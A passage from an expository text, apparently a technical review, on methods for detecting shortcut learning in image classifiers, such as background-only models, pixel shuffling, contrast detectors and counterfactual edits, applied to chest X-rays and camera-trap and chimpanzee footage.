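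Developers could compare sensitivity and false-alarm rates between sites at the same cut-off. Comparing the share of patients flagged at each site would not work, because hospitals differ in the proportion of their patients who are sick. Measuring sensitivity precisely requires many positive cases. With 39 cases, the number at Zech and colleagues' held-out hospital, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

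The test requires retraining the model many times, so a hospital could not run it on a finished product it had bought. It detects whether a training method tends to produce a shortcut, and Brown and colleagues note that it does not measure how large the effect is.

### What each result justifies

If a probe can predict the site from a model's features, those features contain the information the model would need for a location-bound shortcut. Developers then have a reason to calculate the site-only score for the training data and, if it is high, to balance the labels across sites or test directly whether the model uses the site information. The probe result alone is not a reason to reject the model, since all 20 models in PathoROB would fail that standard.

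A probe that predicts the site no better than chance is more reassuring if it uses the same features as the final diagnosis. If both the probe and the diagnosis are weighted sums of those features, and diagnosis scores were clearly higher at one site, a probe with the same weights as the diagnosis could beat chance. Chance performance by a probe trained on enough images with balanced labels therefore makes a large overall shift in scores between those sites unlikely. The same result at an earlier layer is weaker evidence, because later layers may combine the features in ways that a simple probe cannot.

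Checking which images group together is a weaker test than training a probe. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) grouped camera-trap images by their features and traced the wolf images back to their cameras. The examples shown from each wolf group came from six locations, so those groups did not simply follow the camera, although some groups in the study did follow background such as snow. A probe might still identify the camera from the same features, just as one could identify the medical centre from Virchow2's features.

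Like the site-only score, a negative result applies only to the sites the developers listed. The model could still rely on cues that are equally common at every site, such as chest drains.

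## Testing with the subject removed or scrambled

A probe can show that a model has encoded the site, but not how well the subject's surroundings predict the label. To measure that, developers remove the subject from every training image, keep the labels, and train a new model on what is left. If this background-only model beats chance on new images, the surroundings contain a cue that other models could learn. The fallen log in the roe deer's clearing would be such a cue. Unlike the site-only score, this test doesn't need a list of sites, so it can pick up cues that nobody has recorded.

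If a model trained on images without the animal scores well, the surroundings contain a shortcut. The model that developers plan to deploy may make little use of that shortcut, because it can also learn from the animal. Developers can check by testing the finished model on images with the subject removed. If it still predicts the labels well, it must be using the surroundings. If it fails, the reason is less clear, because a blank patch in the middle of a picture is unlike anything in its training and may disrupt its predictions.

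### Chimpanzee videos without the chimpanzee

Most studies create their background-only images by editing the subject out. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025) uses real empty scenes instead. It contains 5,070 pairs of 15-second videos from 389 camera locations in six African countries. One video in each pair shows a chimpanzee, and the other shows the same camera's view without one, usually filmed within an hour of the first. Volunteers labelled what the chimpanzees were doing, and experts grouped the labels into 14 kinds of behaviour.

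To train background-only models, the researchers gave each empty video the behaviour labels of the chimpanzee video it was paired with. They tested every model on videos with a chimpanzee, which made the task harder for the background-only models because their training videos contained none. They also split the videos in two ways, one with test videos from cameras used in training and one with test videos from new cameras, and kept the mix of behaviours about the same in both.

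The main measure was mean average precision. For each behaviour, the model ranks the test videos by how likely they are to show it, and its average precision is high if the videos that do show it are near the top. The final score is the mean over all behaviours, and a perfect score is 100. The table gives results for a 3D ResNet-50, a convolutional network that processes several frames together, and MViT-V2, a transformer.

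| Training input | 3D ResNet-50, shared locations | 3D ResNet-50, new locations | MViT-V2, shared locations | MViT-V2, new locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos with the chimpanzee | 49.3 | 30.9 | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| Empty videos | 31.7 | 21.4 | 32.7 | 24.0 |
| Videos with the chimpanzee masked out | 32.9 | 21.6 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Chimpanzee and empty videos together | 53.6 | 39.2 | 53.5 | 38.1 |
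| Label frequencies only | 14.7 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

Brookes and colleagues emphasise that background-only models reach about 65% of the score of models trained on the animal. This ratio overstates how informative the background is, because a program that uses only the frequency of each behaviour already scores about 15. With that baseline subtracted from both scores, the 3D ResNet-50's background-only score is 49% of its full score at shared locations (17.0 of 34.6 points) and 41% at new ones (6.5 of 16.0).

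The fall from 17.0 to 6.5 points suggests that most of what the background-only model learned applied only to particular cameras. The remaining 6.5 points come from scenery that predicts behaviour more widely. Brookes and colleagues cite trees for climbing, paths for travel and termite mounds for feeding. Like chest drains in X-rays, these cues work at new sites, but a model that relied on them would make mistakes when a chimpanzee walked past a termite mound without feeding.

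A simpler network, the 2D ResNet-50, scored 18.1 at new locations when trained on chimpanzees and 18.3 when trained on empty scenes. At shared locations, it scored 41.3 and 30.0, respectively. Training on chimpanzees rather than empty scenes improved its score only at the shared locations.

The researchers also combined the features of the two separately trained 3D ResNet-50s, one for chimpanzee videos and one for empty videos. This raised the score at new locations from 30.9 to 39.2. The extra background information could help even at unfamiliar cameras because the combined model also received an empty video from each test camera, so it could compare the scene with and without the animal.

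Another experiment supports this explanation. During training, the researchers subtracted the features of the empty video from those of the chimpanzee video, then phased out the subtraction. The 3D ResNet-50's score at new locations rose to 36.3, and MViT-V2's rose from 35.3 to 39.0. Both adding and subtracting background features helped, perhaps because a model may identify the animal's movements more easily when it has information about the empty scene. The gain from adding background features therefore does not show that scenery is a reliable guide to behaviour.

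Ordinary training videos can also contain background-only footage, because an animal may walk out of view after a few seconds while the label still applies to the whole clip. Brookes and colleagues simulated this by adding as many empty frames as there were original ones. MViT-V2's average precision, pooled over all behaviours, fell by 0.4 points at shared locations but by 6.4 at new ones, so an internal test would have missed nearly all of the drop.

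### The outline of a missing animal

Few datasets include a matching empty scene for every image, so researchers usually have to edit the subject out. Brookes and colleagues also tried this, filling the chimpanzee's outline with the average colour of the frame. All three networks scored 0.3 to 2.1 points higher when trained on these masked videos than when trained on truly empty ones, at both shared and new locations.

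One likely reason is that a moving, chimpanzee-shaped patch still shows the animal's posture and path. Another possible reason is that a masked video has the same light and weather as the original, while the empty video may come from an hour later. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the differences are small enough that masking would have led to much the same conclusion about the background.

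The outline could matter more when the task is to recognise an individual. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested models that match photographs of the same jaguar, which they should do by its coat pattern. Blacking out the jaguar leaves a hole that reveals its pose and the photographer's framing, so the researchers used an image generator to fill the hole with plausible scenery (inpainting).

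They gave these images to 16 existing models without retraining them, and divided each model's score on the scenery by its score on the jaguar alone. The ratios ranged from 0.52 to 1.17. Three models had ratios above 1, so they matched photographs of the same jaguar better by the scenery than by the animal. A model trained on wildlife had the lowest ratio, while a general-purpose model with the same network design had a ratio of 1.03. A high ratio can also mean that a model is poor at telling coats apart, so the ratio should be reported with both scores.

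Inpainting doesn't always remove the subject completely. *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans* (2023) erased people from videos and found that 96.3% had nobody left in them. The failures included small figures, people in crowds and cases where the person's outline remained.

### X-rays without lungs

In medical images, researchers can cover the organ with a rectangle to hide its outline. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained networks to detect five conditions on complete images, images with the lungs removed, or images of the lungs alone. They made each edited version in two ways, cutting along the outline of the lungs or along a rectangle.

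Networks trained and tested on chest X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs still had AUCs of at least 0.74, the lowest being for pneumonia. A model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the projection of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so the area outside the rectangle must have contained more information than those three facts.

Some of that information could be medical, since an enlarged heart lies partly outside the lungs and fluid can collect around them. Sourget and colleagues therefore showed a sample of the images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The resident found two of the 35 cases in images without lungs, one of which was an enlarged heart. This makes it less likely that the networks were using signs a doctor would recognise, although it relies on one person's judgement.

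The networks trained on complete X-rays also did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone, for all five conditions. This is evidence that they used the surroundings, not just that they could have. It does not show that they ignored the lungs, because an image of the lungs alone is mostly black and looks less like a complete X-ray than an image with only the lungs missing. When Sourget and colleagues left a margin of about 50 pixels around the lungs in 512-pixel-wide images, the networks did nearly as well as on complete images.

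The networks trained with a rectangle over the lungs had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 on complete X-rays from NIH's collection. Scores this low would be expected if the networks had learned cues specific to PadChest. But the scores might also be low because the training images never showed lungs, and networks trained on the lungs alone did little better (0.53 to 0.60).

Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, removed the lungs gradually and retrained the network at each step. If only the lungs contained information about pneumonia, the AUC should have fallen to 0.5 once they were completely gone. It was still about 0.88 for PadChest, 0.79 for a set of NIH images and 0.74 for CheXpert. The PadChest result is higher than Sourget and colleagues' 0.74 for pneumonia, perhaps because del Tejo Catalá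 and colleagues compared pneumonia patients with healthy patients instead of everyone without pneumonia. Using rectangles instead of lung-shaped masks made no significant difference on PadChest, so the outline of the lungs does not explain its result.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with the lungs alone and adding the surroundings step by step. The AUC rose steadily for PadChest but hardly changed for CheXpert, even though a model could predict pneumonia from CheXpert's surroundings without the lungs. The surroundings and the lungs must therefore have contained overlapping information, such as contrast or sharpness that affects the whole image. Developers who checked only whether adding the surroundings improved the AUC would have wrongly concluded that CheXpert had no shortcut.

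### Shuffling the pixels

Some cues are spread across the whole image, so cutting out the subject does not isolate them. Ong Ly and colleagues proposed randomly rearranging the pixels instead, which destroys the subject's shape. An X-ray then looks like grey noise but has exactly as many dark and bright pixels as before.

The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on the original images and measure its AUC on an internal test.
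2. Train a new model of the same type on shuffled images, with a new random order for each image on every pass through the data. Measure its AUC on shuffled test images.
3. Calculate the estimated external AUC as *source AUC* − *shuffled AUC* + 0.5.

The shuffled model can use only how often each brightness level occurs. Ong Ly and colleagues assume that any skill it has comes from machine settings and other site features that won't transfer. The formula subtracts this skill, measured as the shuffled AUC minus 0.5, from the original AUC. For MIMIC-CXR, the estimate is 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72. The model's actual AUC was 0.73 on CheXpert and 0.76 on NIH's images.

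The researchers applied the method to 13 datasets from 207,487 patients. Besides X-rays, these included CT scans, heart recordings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs), lung sounds and written discharge summaries. They shuffled time points in the heart and lung recordings, and words and letters in the summaries. The table shows some of the results. A few estimates differ by 0.01 from values calculated from the rounded figures.

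| Training data | Source AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Observed external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert X-rays (tested on MIMIC-CXR) | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for scarring lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| *Average over all datasets* | *0.87* | *0.73* | *0.64* | *0.68* |

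On average, the internal test overstated external performance by 0.20, and the formula understated it by 0.04. The 0.04 understates the formula's typical error because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Its average absolute error was about 0.05 over the 11 pairs of training and external data. Guessing 0.70 for every pair would have given an error of about 0.06, although nobody could have known in advance that 0.70 was a good guess. Without the ECGs, the formula's average absolute error falls to 0.03, and the constant guess's stays at 0.06. The formula therefore seems to help predict how well a model will transfer, but 11 pairs, several of which share datasets, are not much evidence.

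### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that a model fully uses any available shortcut. Suppose brightness alone predicts a disease with an AUC of 0.80, but the disease is so easy to see that a model learns to recognise it directly and doesn't use brightness. The model's AUC might be 0.99 at every hospital, yet the formula would predict 0.69. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that models are less prone to shortcuts when the real sign is easy to detect, such as a metal hip in a CT scan.

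Brightness can also carry real signs of disease. To check for this, the researchers tested the shuffled models on shuffled data from the external sites. The average AUC was 0.52, so most of what these models had learned did not transfer. The ECG model was the exception, with an AUC of 0.60. One of the two conditions it had to identify was a thickened heart muscle, which often produces higher voltages, and shuffling a recording doesn't change its voltages. The formula probably subtracted some genuine medical information as if it were a shortcut.

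It is not always clear whether such information should count as a shortcut. Ong Ly and colleagues point out that obesity raises the risk of an enlarged heart and may also change the overall brightness of an X-ray. A model that relied on signs of obesity might do well at many hospitals but lose accuracy in a population with little obesity.

The estimate can also be too high, because shuffling destroys many shortcuts along with the subject. A laterality marker becomes a few hundred scattered white pixels. A model trained on shuffled images may still detect these pixels if only one hospital's images have a marker, but it can't distinguish two hospitals that use markers of the same size and brightness in different corners. Ong Ly and colleagues therefore warn that their estimate is not a strict lower bound on external performance.

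Shuffling an image's pixels also removes cues in its fine texture. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained networks to tell which of three large collections of everyday images a picture came from, a task where guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Accuracy was 82.0% on the original images and 52.2% after they shuffled the pixels at random. But when they cut each image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and shuffled those, accuracy stayed close to 82%.

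Most of what distinguished these collections was therefore in small patches, and pixel shuffling removed much of it. In everyday photographs, some of that information is recognisable content, such as fur or lettering, rather than a trace of how the image was made or processed. Pixel shuffling could still remove such traces from medical images, because noise, sharpness and compression all depend on the relationship between neighbouring pixels. Shuffling squares would preserve these traces, but also small areas of diseased tissue.

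A shuffled AUC near 0.5 rules out only shortcuts based on overall brightness or colour. Ong Ly and colleagues note that developers can instead hide the subject another way, such as by masking the lungs, and use the same formula. The result would then depend on whether the mask hid all signs of the disease.

### Detectors for contrast and sharpness

If developers suspect a particular cue that is spread across the whole image, they can train a network to detect only that cue. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) did this for contrast in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR into two halves and changed the contrast of one half. A network trained to separate the halves had no disease to learn from, so it had to use contrast. They trained a second network the same way for sharpness.

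Before using these detectors, the researchers tested them on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and period, so contrast and sharpness should not have differed between them. A good detector should therefore have an AUC near 0.5, and the AUCs for five network designs ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. The researchers then changed the contrast or sharpness of only the positive images, and every detector separated the two groups perfectly.

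The test on unaltered images is an advantage over pixel shuffling because it checks that the disease itself doesn't trigger the detector. The test depends on the Henry Ford images being free of the shortcut. The evidence is that a COVID-19 model trained on them did about as well on three external datasets (AUC 0.75 to 0.79) as it did internally (AUC 0.78).

Zhang and colleagues then ran the detectors on four other COVID-19 datasets. An AUC well above or below 0.5 means contrast or sharpness differs between positive and negative images. On COVIDx, a public dataset that many developers had used, the sharpness detector had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On the three datasets curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

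A COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx had an internal AUC of 1.00, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three external datasets. The detectors had correctly identified COVIDx as the dataset with a problem. They don't show how much of the drop came from contrast and sharpness, since COVIDx may have contained other shortcuts. Developers also have to think of a cue before they can build a detector for it, and a clean result from these detectors doesn't rule out shortcuts based on markers, posture or scenery.

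### Keeping only the subject

The reverse approach is to remove everything except the subject, for example by cropping camera-trap pictures to the animal. If the model's internal test score falls, it may have lost a shortcut in the surroundings, but even if the score holds, there may still be a shortcut inside the subject.

*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compared complete X-rays with images of the lungs alone, using 2,678 images from several sources. The best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83 when only the lungs were shown. The researchers think the models had been using printed text such as "AP Portable", which marks images from portable X-ray machines.

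As in Dack and Dai's experiment, removing the surroundings left information about the source in the images. A network trained to identify the source of an X-ray had an F1 score of 0.93 on complete images and 0.78 on lungs alone. With only the lungs visible, its F1 score for one of the main sources was still 0.91. That source had supplied most of the normal images, so a model could still use the source as a shortcut.

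*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that models trained on the lung region alone did marginally worse at British hospitals than models trained on complete images, although two of the lung-only models improved slightly on international data. If harmful shortcuts lay mainly outside the lungs, the lung-only models should generally have done better at new hospitals. The researchers attribute the loss to the removal of shortcuts such as printed annotations, but this would explain a loss at hospitals outside the training data only if the annotations were useful there too.

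*Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* compared keeping only the lungs with removing them. Training one network on the lungs alone lowered its accuracy by about 2%. Removing the lungs barely changed accuracy, and some networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. Running both tests shows how much the information in the two parts of the image overlaps, which a small drop in either test alone would not reveal.

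Cutting out the subject can also add a cue. In their glaucoma experiments, Sourget and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. With the disc removed, the networks' AUC was close to chance (0.58, or 0.44 with a rectangular cut-out), so the surroundings seemed to contain no useful shortcut. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the cut-out around the disc in glaucoma images only, the AUC of networks trained on the disc alone rose to 1.0. These networks were evidently very sensitive to the size of the visible area, and disc size by itself is not a sign of glaucoma.

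Brain scans raise a similar problem, because researchers routinely use software to remove the skull before training. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) compared 990 scans from people with Alzheimer's disease with 990 from people without it. The average AUC was 0.71 with the skull and 0.82 without it. The researchers then turned the stripped scans into black-and-white shapes, removing nearly all the detail inside the brain. The AUC was still 0.82 at the best setting.

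Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the sharp outline created by removing the skull, and call this a shortcut. The evidence is less clear than for a hospital marker. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline can be a real sign of the disease. Black-and-white versions of the scans with the skull still in place also reached an AUC of 0.78, so part of the improvement may come from simplifying the image. To find out whether the outline is misleading, researchers would need to know whether the skull-removal software draws it differently for patients and healthy people whose brains have the same shape.

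## Testing by editing backgrounds and site marks

A background-only model can reveal a cue in the surroundings. To test whether the finished model uses that cue, developers can make counterfactual edits, which change only the cue in real images, and see whether the predictions change. DeGrave and colleagues made such an edit when they swapped the laterality markers of two X-rays.

The test has five steps:

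1. Choose a cue, such as the background, a laterality marker or the printed strip with the camera's name.
2. Change only that cue in a set of real images that played no part in training.
3. Make a control edit to the same images, which disturbs each image about as much but leaves the cue as it was.
4. Run the finished model on the original images and on both edited sets.
5. Count the predictions that each edit changed, and subtract the control's count.

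The test needs only the model's predictions, so a hospital could run it on a product it has bought. Counting changed predictions doesn't require labels.

### Why only the difference counts

In an invented example, developers have 500 camera-trap pictures, each with one animal. They cut out every animal and paste it into an empty picture from another camera, and 30% of the classifier's predictions change. When they paste every animal back into its own picture, 6% change.

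Re-pasting leaves the background unchanged, so the 6% of predictions that change must have other causes. Cut edges, blending and resizing can change a prediction, and some predictions may be so close to a tie that any disturbance reverses them. Moving an animal to another camera's background has the same side effects, so the estimated effect of the background is the difference between the two rates, 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the pictures are independent. Another classifier might change 30% of its predictions after a move and 28% after re-pasting. Without the re-pasting control, it would look just as dependent on the background, although its main weakness would be sensitivity to pasting.

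The subtraction assumes that pasting disturbs the image equally on both backgrounds. An animal photographed in full sun looks more out of place in another camera's shaded clearing than in its own picture, so the 24-point estimate may be too high. A stricter control would paste the animal into an empty picture that its own camera took on another day, which would change the light but keep the place the same.

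Developers should also check which species the classifier predicts for the edited images. If the classifier uses the site, its new predictions should lean towards species common at the camera that supplied the background. If the predictions are scattered over many species, the new background may simply have made the animal harder to see.

### The spurious score

For a cue that developers can add to an image, such as a hospital's marker, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score. It is the share of images not already assigned to a class that move into it when the cue is added:

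score = P(model predicts class *j* with the cue | model did not predict *j* without it).

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia in 200 of 1,000 X-rays that lack the marker. The score leaves out those 200 because they are already in the pneumonia class. If adding the marker changes 600 of the other 800 predictions to pneumonia, the score is 600/800, or 0.75.

Adebayo and colleagues used the score to confirm what models had learned from planted shortcuts. They counted a model as relying on a cue if its score for that cue was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class. A real hospital marker could do harm even if a model's score for it fell between those limits.

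The score has no built-in control, so developers should calculate it again with a meaningless patch of the same size. If the patch moves 40 of the 800 X-rays into the pneumonia class, it scores 0.05, and the marker's own effect is about 0.70. The score also misses changes that don't cross the model's cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, a marker that raises every patient's predicted risk from 10% to 40% would score 0. A measure based on log odds, like DeGrave and colleagues', would detect this increase.

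Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build the control into their measure:

reliance = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a matched control edit.

The researchers tested models that answer questions about images. One edit added the name of an absent object to the image. The control added the name of an object that was present, so it also introduced text but was not misleading. The researchers used 100 images to measure how much each model relied on the added text, then compared this with the model's errors on photographs of objects with real handwritten stickers. The rank correlation was 0.93 across nine models that they had not used to design the measure. This is good evidence that a model's response to artificial edits can predict its mistakes on real photographs.

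Reliance can also give a rough forecast of the error rate at a new site. Mohammad and Younis multiply the model's reliance by the share of images in which the cue misleads, then add the model's ordinary error rate. If a model has an ordinary error rate of 5% and a reliance of 24 points, and the cue misleads in half the images at the new site, the forecast is 5 + 0.5 × 24 = 17%.

### Cutting and pasting objects

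*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, the best-known benchmark for background edits. It contains everyday photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle. The researchers cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a class drawn at random. For example, they might paste a bird onto the background of another bird photograph or of a fish photograph. The background gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between the two sets.

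The same-class set is the control. A standard network, ResNet-50, correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random-class backgrounds. Accuracy falls 20 points from the originals to the random-class set, but 14 of those points are lost even when the new background suits the object. Xiao and colleagues point out that pasted images can have rough edges and small traces of the old background. If these flaws are equally common in both edited sets, the 6-point gap between them excludes the errors the flaws cause.

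They also checked that the test works by training a network on images with random-class backgrounds, which did not help predict the label. This network had almost no gap.

Later models are more accurate, but their gaps are not always smaller. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports results for DINOv2, a general-purpose image model trained without labels, and for the paper's own model, iFAM. The table compares these results with those of Xiao and colleagues for ResNet-50.

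| Model | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on all ImageNet classes | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained only on the nine broad classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| DINOv2, base size | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| iFAM | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 |

The base-size DINOv2 is about 11 points more accurate than the first ResNet-50 on both sets of pasted images, but a mismatched background lowers both models' accuracy by the same amount. iFAM has a small accuracy drop, probably because it first finds the regions that contain the object and then classifies the image from those regions alone.

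*LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three newer image models trained on captioned pictures. Their accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points with same-class backgrounds and by 17 to 19 with random-class ones, a gap of 11 to 12 points. The gaps may be this large because the final classifiers were trained on the original ImageNet-9 photographs. ResNet-50 also had a much larger gap when trained only on the nine classes.

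An average over random backgrounds can hide a few combinations that greatly reduce accuracy. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of animal and vehicle onto eight kinds of background. Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest pairing, in which every object has a different background, and another 20 to test it. On new photographs, average accuracy was 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Accuracy for aeroplanes was about 23 points lower on buildings than on random backgrounds, while accuracy for cars was slightly higher on clouds than on random backgrounds.

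Developers who search for the worst background need new images to confirm it, because a background can rank worst among many partly by chance. On the photographs that Li used for the search, the hardest pairing produced a drop of 7.4 points, but after allowing for the search, the true drop could have been as low as 1.3. The 6.6-point drop on new photographs is much stronger evidence.

### Moving animals between cameras

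Ecologists already make composite images of this kind, mainly for training. *Improving the domain adaptation of camera trap image classifiers* describes a study that inserted animal cutouts into empty camera-trap pictures. The study used a factorial design, varying the balance of species, of day and night pictures, and of camera locations in combination to separate their effects. Classifiers did significantly better at new, real locations when the added images covered many locations equally but kept the species in unequal proportions.

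That experiment trains a new classifier on each mixture of images to find which mixture works best. The benefit of varied locations suggests that the classifiers had been relying on backgrounds, but it doesn't show how much any one trained classifier relies on them.

Developers could use the same images for an audit. They would take cutouts from pictures the classifier had not seen in training and paste each animal into empty pictures from its own camera and several others, keeping its size and position the same. They would match day with day and night with night, since a grey infrared animal looks wrong in a colour scene. They would then run the whole system, including the detector, because the crop passed to the classifier still contains some background. They should count animals the detector misses separately from changes in the predicted species.

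This audit can separate the effect of the scenery from the effect of the camera's view of the animal, which a held-out-site test can't do. A cutout keeps its original angle and lighting wherever developers paste it, so only the scenery changes. For the same reason, the audit can't show whether the classifier will recognise animals from the new camera's angle.

The images needed for these edits are easy to get. *WildFiT* (2024), a system for adapting models to new conditions, makes training images by combining a camera's empty pictures with a small library of animal cutouts. Developers could make test images for an audit the same way as soon as a new camera has taken some empty pictures, without waiting for labeled pictures of animals.

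### Removing the disease and keeping the hospital

A disease is hard to cut out of an X-ray and paste elsewhere, so researchers use image generators to redraw part of the picture. For *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on 487,680 chest X-rays. The user marks one area to change and another to keep, and the software undoes any change in the second.

The researchers used it to remove the signs of COVID-19 from Spanish X-rays while leaving the hospitals' marks in place. This produced 2,774 images that a detector should classify as negative. They made a similar set for collapsed lungs, removing the collapse but keeping the chest drain.

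| Detector | Training data | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Positives from Spain, negatives from Boston | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Both from the same Spanish project | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung | Drains almost always accompany a collapsed lung | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung | Another collection, with drains outlined in training | 93.7% | 81.7% |

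The detector trained on Spanish positives and Boston negatives still classified about 94% of the edited X-rays as positive, although the visible disease was gone. It was very probably using marks of the source, because leftover signs of COVID-19 or traces of the editing should also have affected the other COVID-19 detector, whose accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy figures for real and edited images are not strictly comparable, because the edited sets contain only negatives, and a detector that classified every X-ray as negative would score 100% on them.

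The chest-drain result shows that edits can expose a cue that a held-out-site test may miss because the cue also works at other hospitals. Edits can also supply rare cases. The real test set had only 16 X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung, while editing produced 628.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, tested whether editing images changes more predictions when a model's shortcut is stronger. They trained ten models to detect fluid around the lungs, varying how closely fluid was linked to the X-ray's projection in the training data, and used a generator to change the projection of test images. The edits changed 11% of predictions when there was no link in the training data and 47% when the link was strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten models and would not have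 revealed the shortcut.

The 11% is a baseline, like the 6% in the invented example, because a model trained without the link had little reason to use the projection. Developers with only one finished model have no such baseline. They could make a null edit, using the generator to redraw each X-ray with its projection unchanged, and count the predictions that change. Xing and colleagues already use null edits to measure how well their generator preserves an image.

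### RoentMod

Editing tools can also add a disease to an image. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that alters a real chest X-ray according to a short written request, such as "right upper lobe mass". The software first adds random noise to the X-ray. RoentGen, a generator trained on X-rays from Boston, then removes the noise step by step, guided by the request. Adding more noise lets the generator change the image more, which helps it add the disease but can also alter the patient's anatomy.

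A radiologist and a radiology resident each judged 400 edited X-rays without seeing the requests. They found 93% of the images realistic. For six of the eight conditions, they saw the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases. The rates were lower for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the researchers dropped those two. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which Cooke and colleagues acknowledge may have made the ratings too favourable.

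The researchers then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on the edited images. In every model, adding one disease changed the scores for all the others. In Ark+, a large general-purpose model for chest X-rays, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seemed to treat one sign of illness as evidence of many illnesses.

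Some of these changes may have been correct. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to add fluid in the lungs, compared with 35% to 50% for most other conditions. A model that gave a higher score for an enlarged heart may have recognised one. The researchers also compared the edited images with untouched originals instead of null edits. Ark+ and another large model tended to predict fluid in the lungs whatever disease had been added, which could be a shortcut or a reaction to traces left by the generator.

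The retraining results partly support the shortcut explanation. A model trained on both real and edited X-rays had a higher AUC on outside data for five of the six conditions, although the additional training images may have helped in other ways. These edits don't test for location-bound shortcuts, because they add diseases and leave the hospital's marks unchanged. The method of Pérez-García and colleagues is better suited to that test.

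### When edits mislead

Pasting affects some models much more than others. Li pasted 800 objects back onto their own backgrounds and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight. On the new photographs, 6 of the 20 test classifiers failed this check. Even a classifier that passes may be unstable, since 40 new errors and 40 new correct answers would cancel out. Counting every changed prediction is safer. Li also blurred the edges of the cutouts or trimmed them by one pixel, and the hardest pairing still produced a drop of 6.2 to 6.8 points, so seams are unlikely to explain that result.

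A generator can alter the disease along with the cue because it may have learned the same correlation as the model under test. Pérez-García and colleagues found that LANCE, an editor controlled only by text, also removed the chest drain when asked to remove a collapsed lung. When asked to remove COVID-19, it changed the laterality markers and reduced the contrast. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) gives examples in which editing a finding on a chest X-ray also changed the patient's apparent race and sex.

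Developers can check for such side effects with a separate classifier. Xing and colleagues' classifier agreed with the original label for fluid around the lungs in 73% of images after they changed the projection, compared with 83% after they changed the patient's apparent age. Some of the disagreement is the classifier's own error, but the difference suggests that changing the projection sometimes altered the signs of fluid. Developers can prevent changes to part of an image by marking it, but someone has to draw the outline, and some editing tools leave a visible border around the edited area.

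Edits can also create scenes the model will never encounter. Trucks on the sea were among Li's most harmful combinations, but only 2% of the truck photographs in the source collection show the sea. For camera traps, developers should use backgrounds from places where the species could live. *HullProbe* (2026), a test for ship classifiers, avoids implausible images by swapping matching parts between photographs of real ships.

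Like the contrast and sharpness detectors, editing tests only check cues that someone has thought of, and a clean result for one cue is weak evidence about another. Across 18 models, Mohammad and Younis found no clear relationship between reliance on text in the image and reliance on the surrounding scene (rank correlation −0.34, 95% interval −0.76 to 0.20).

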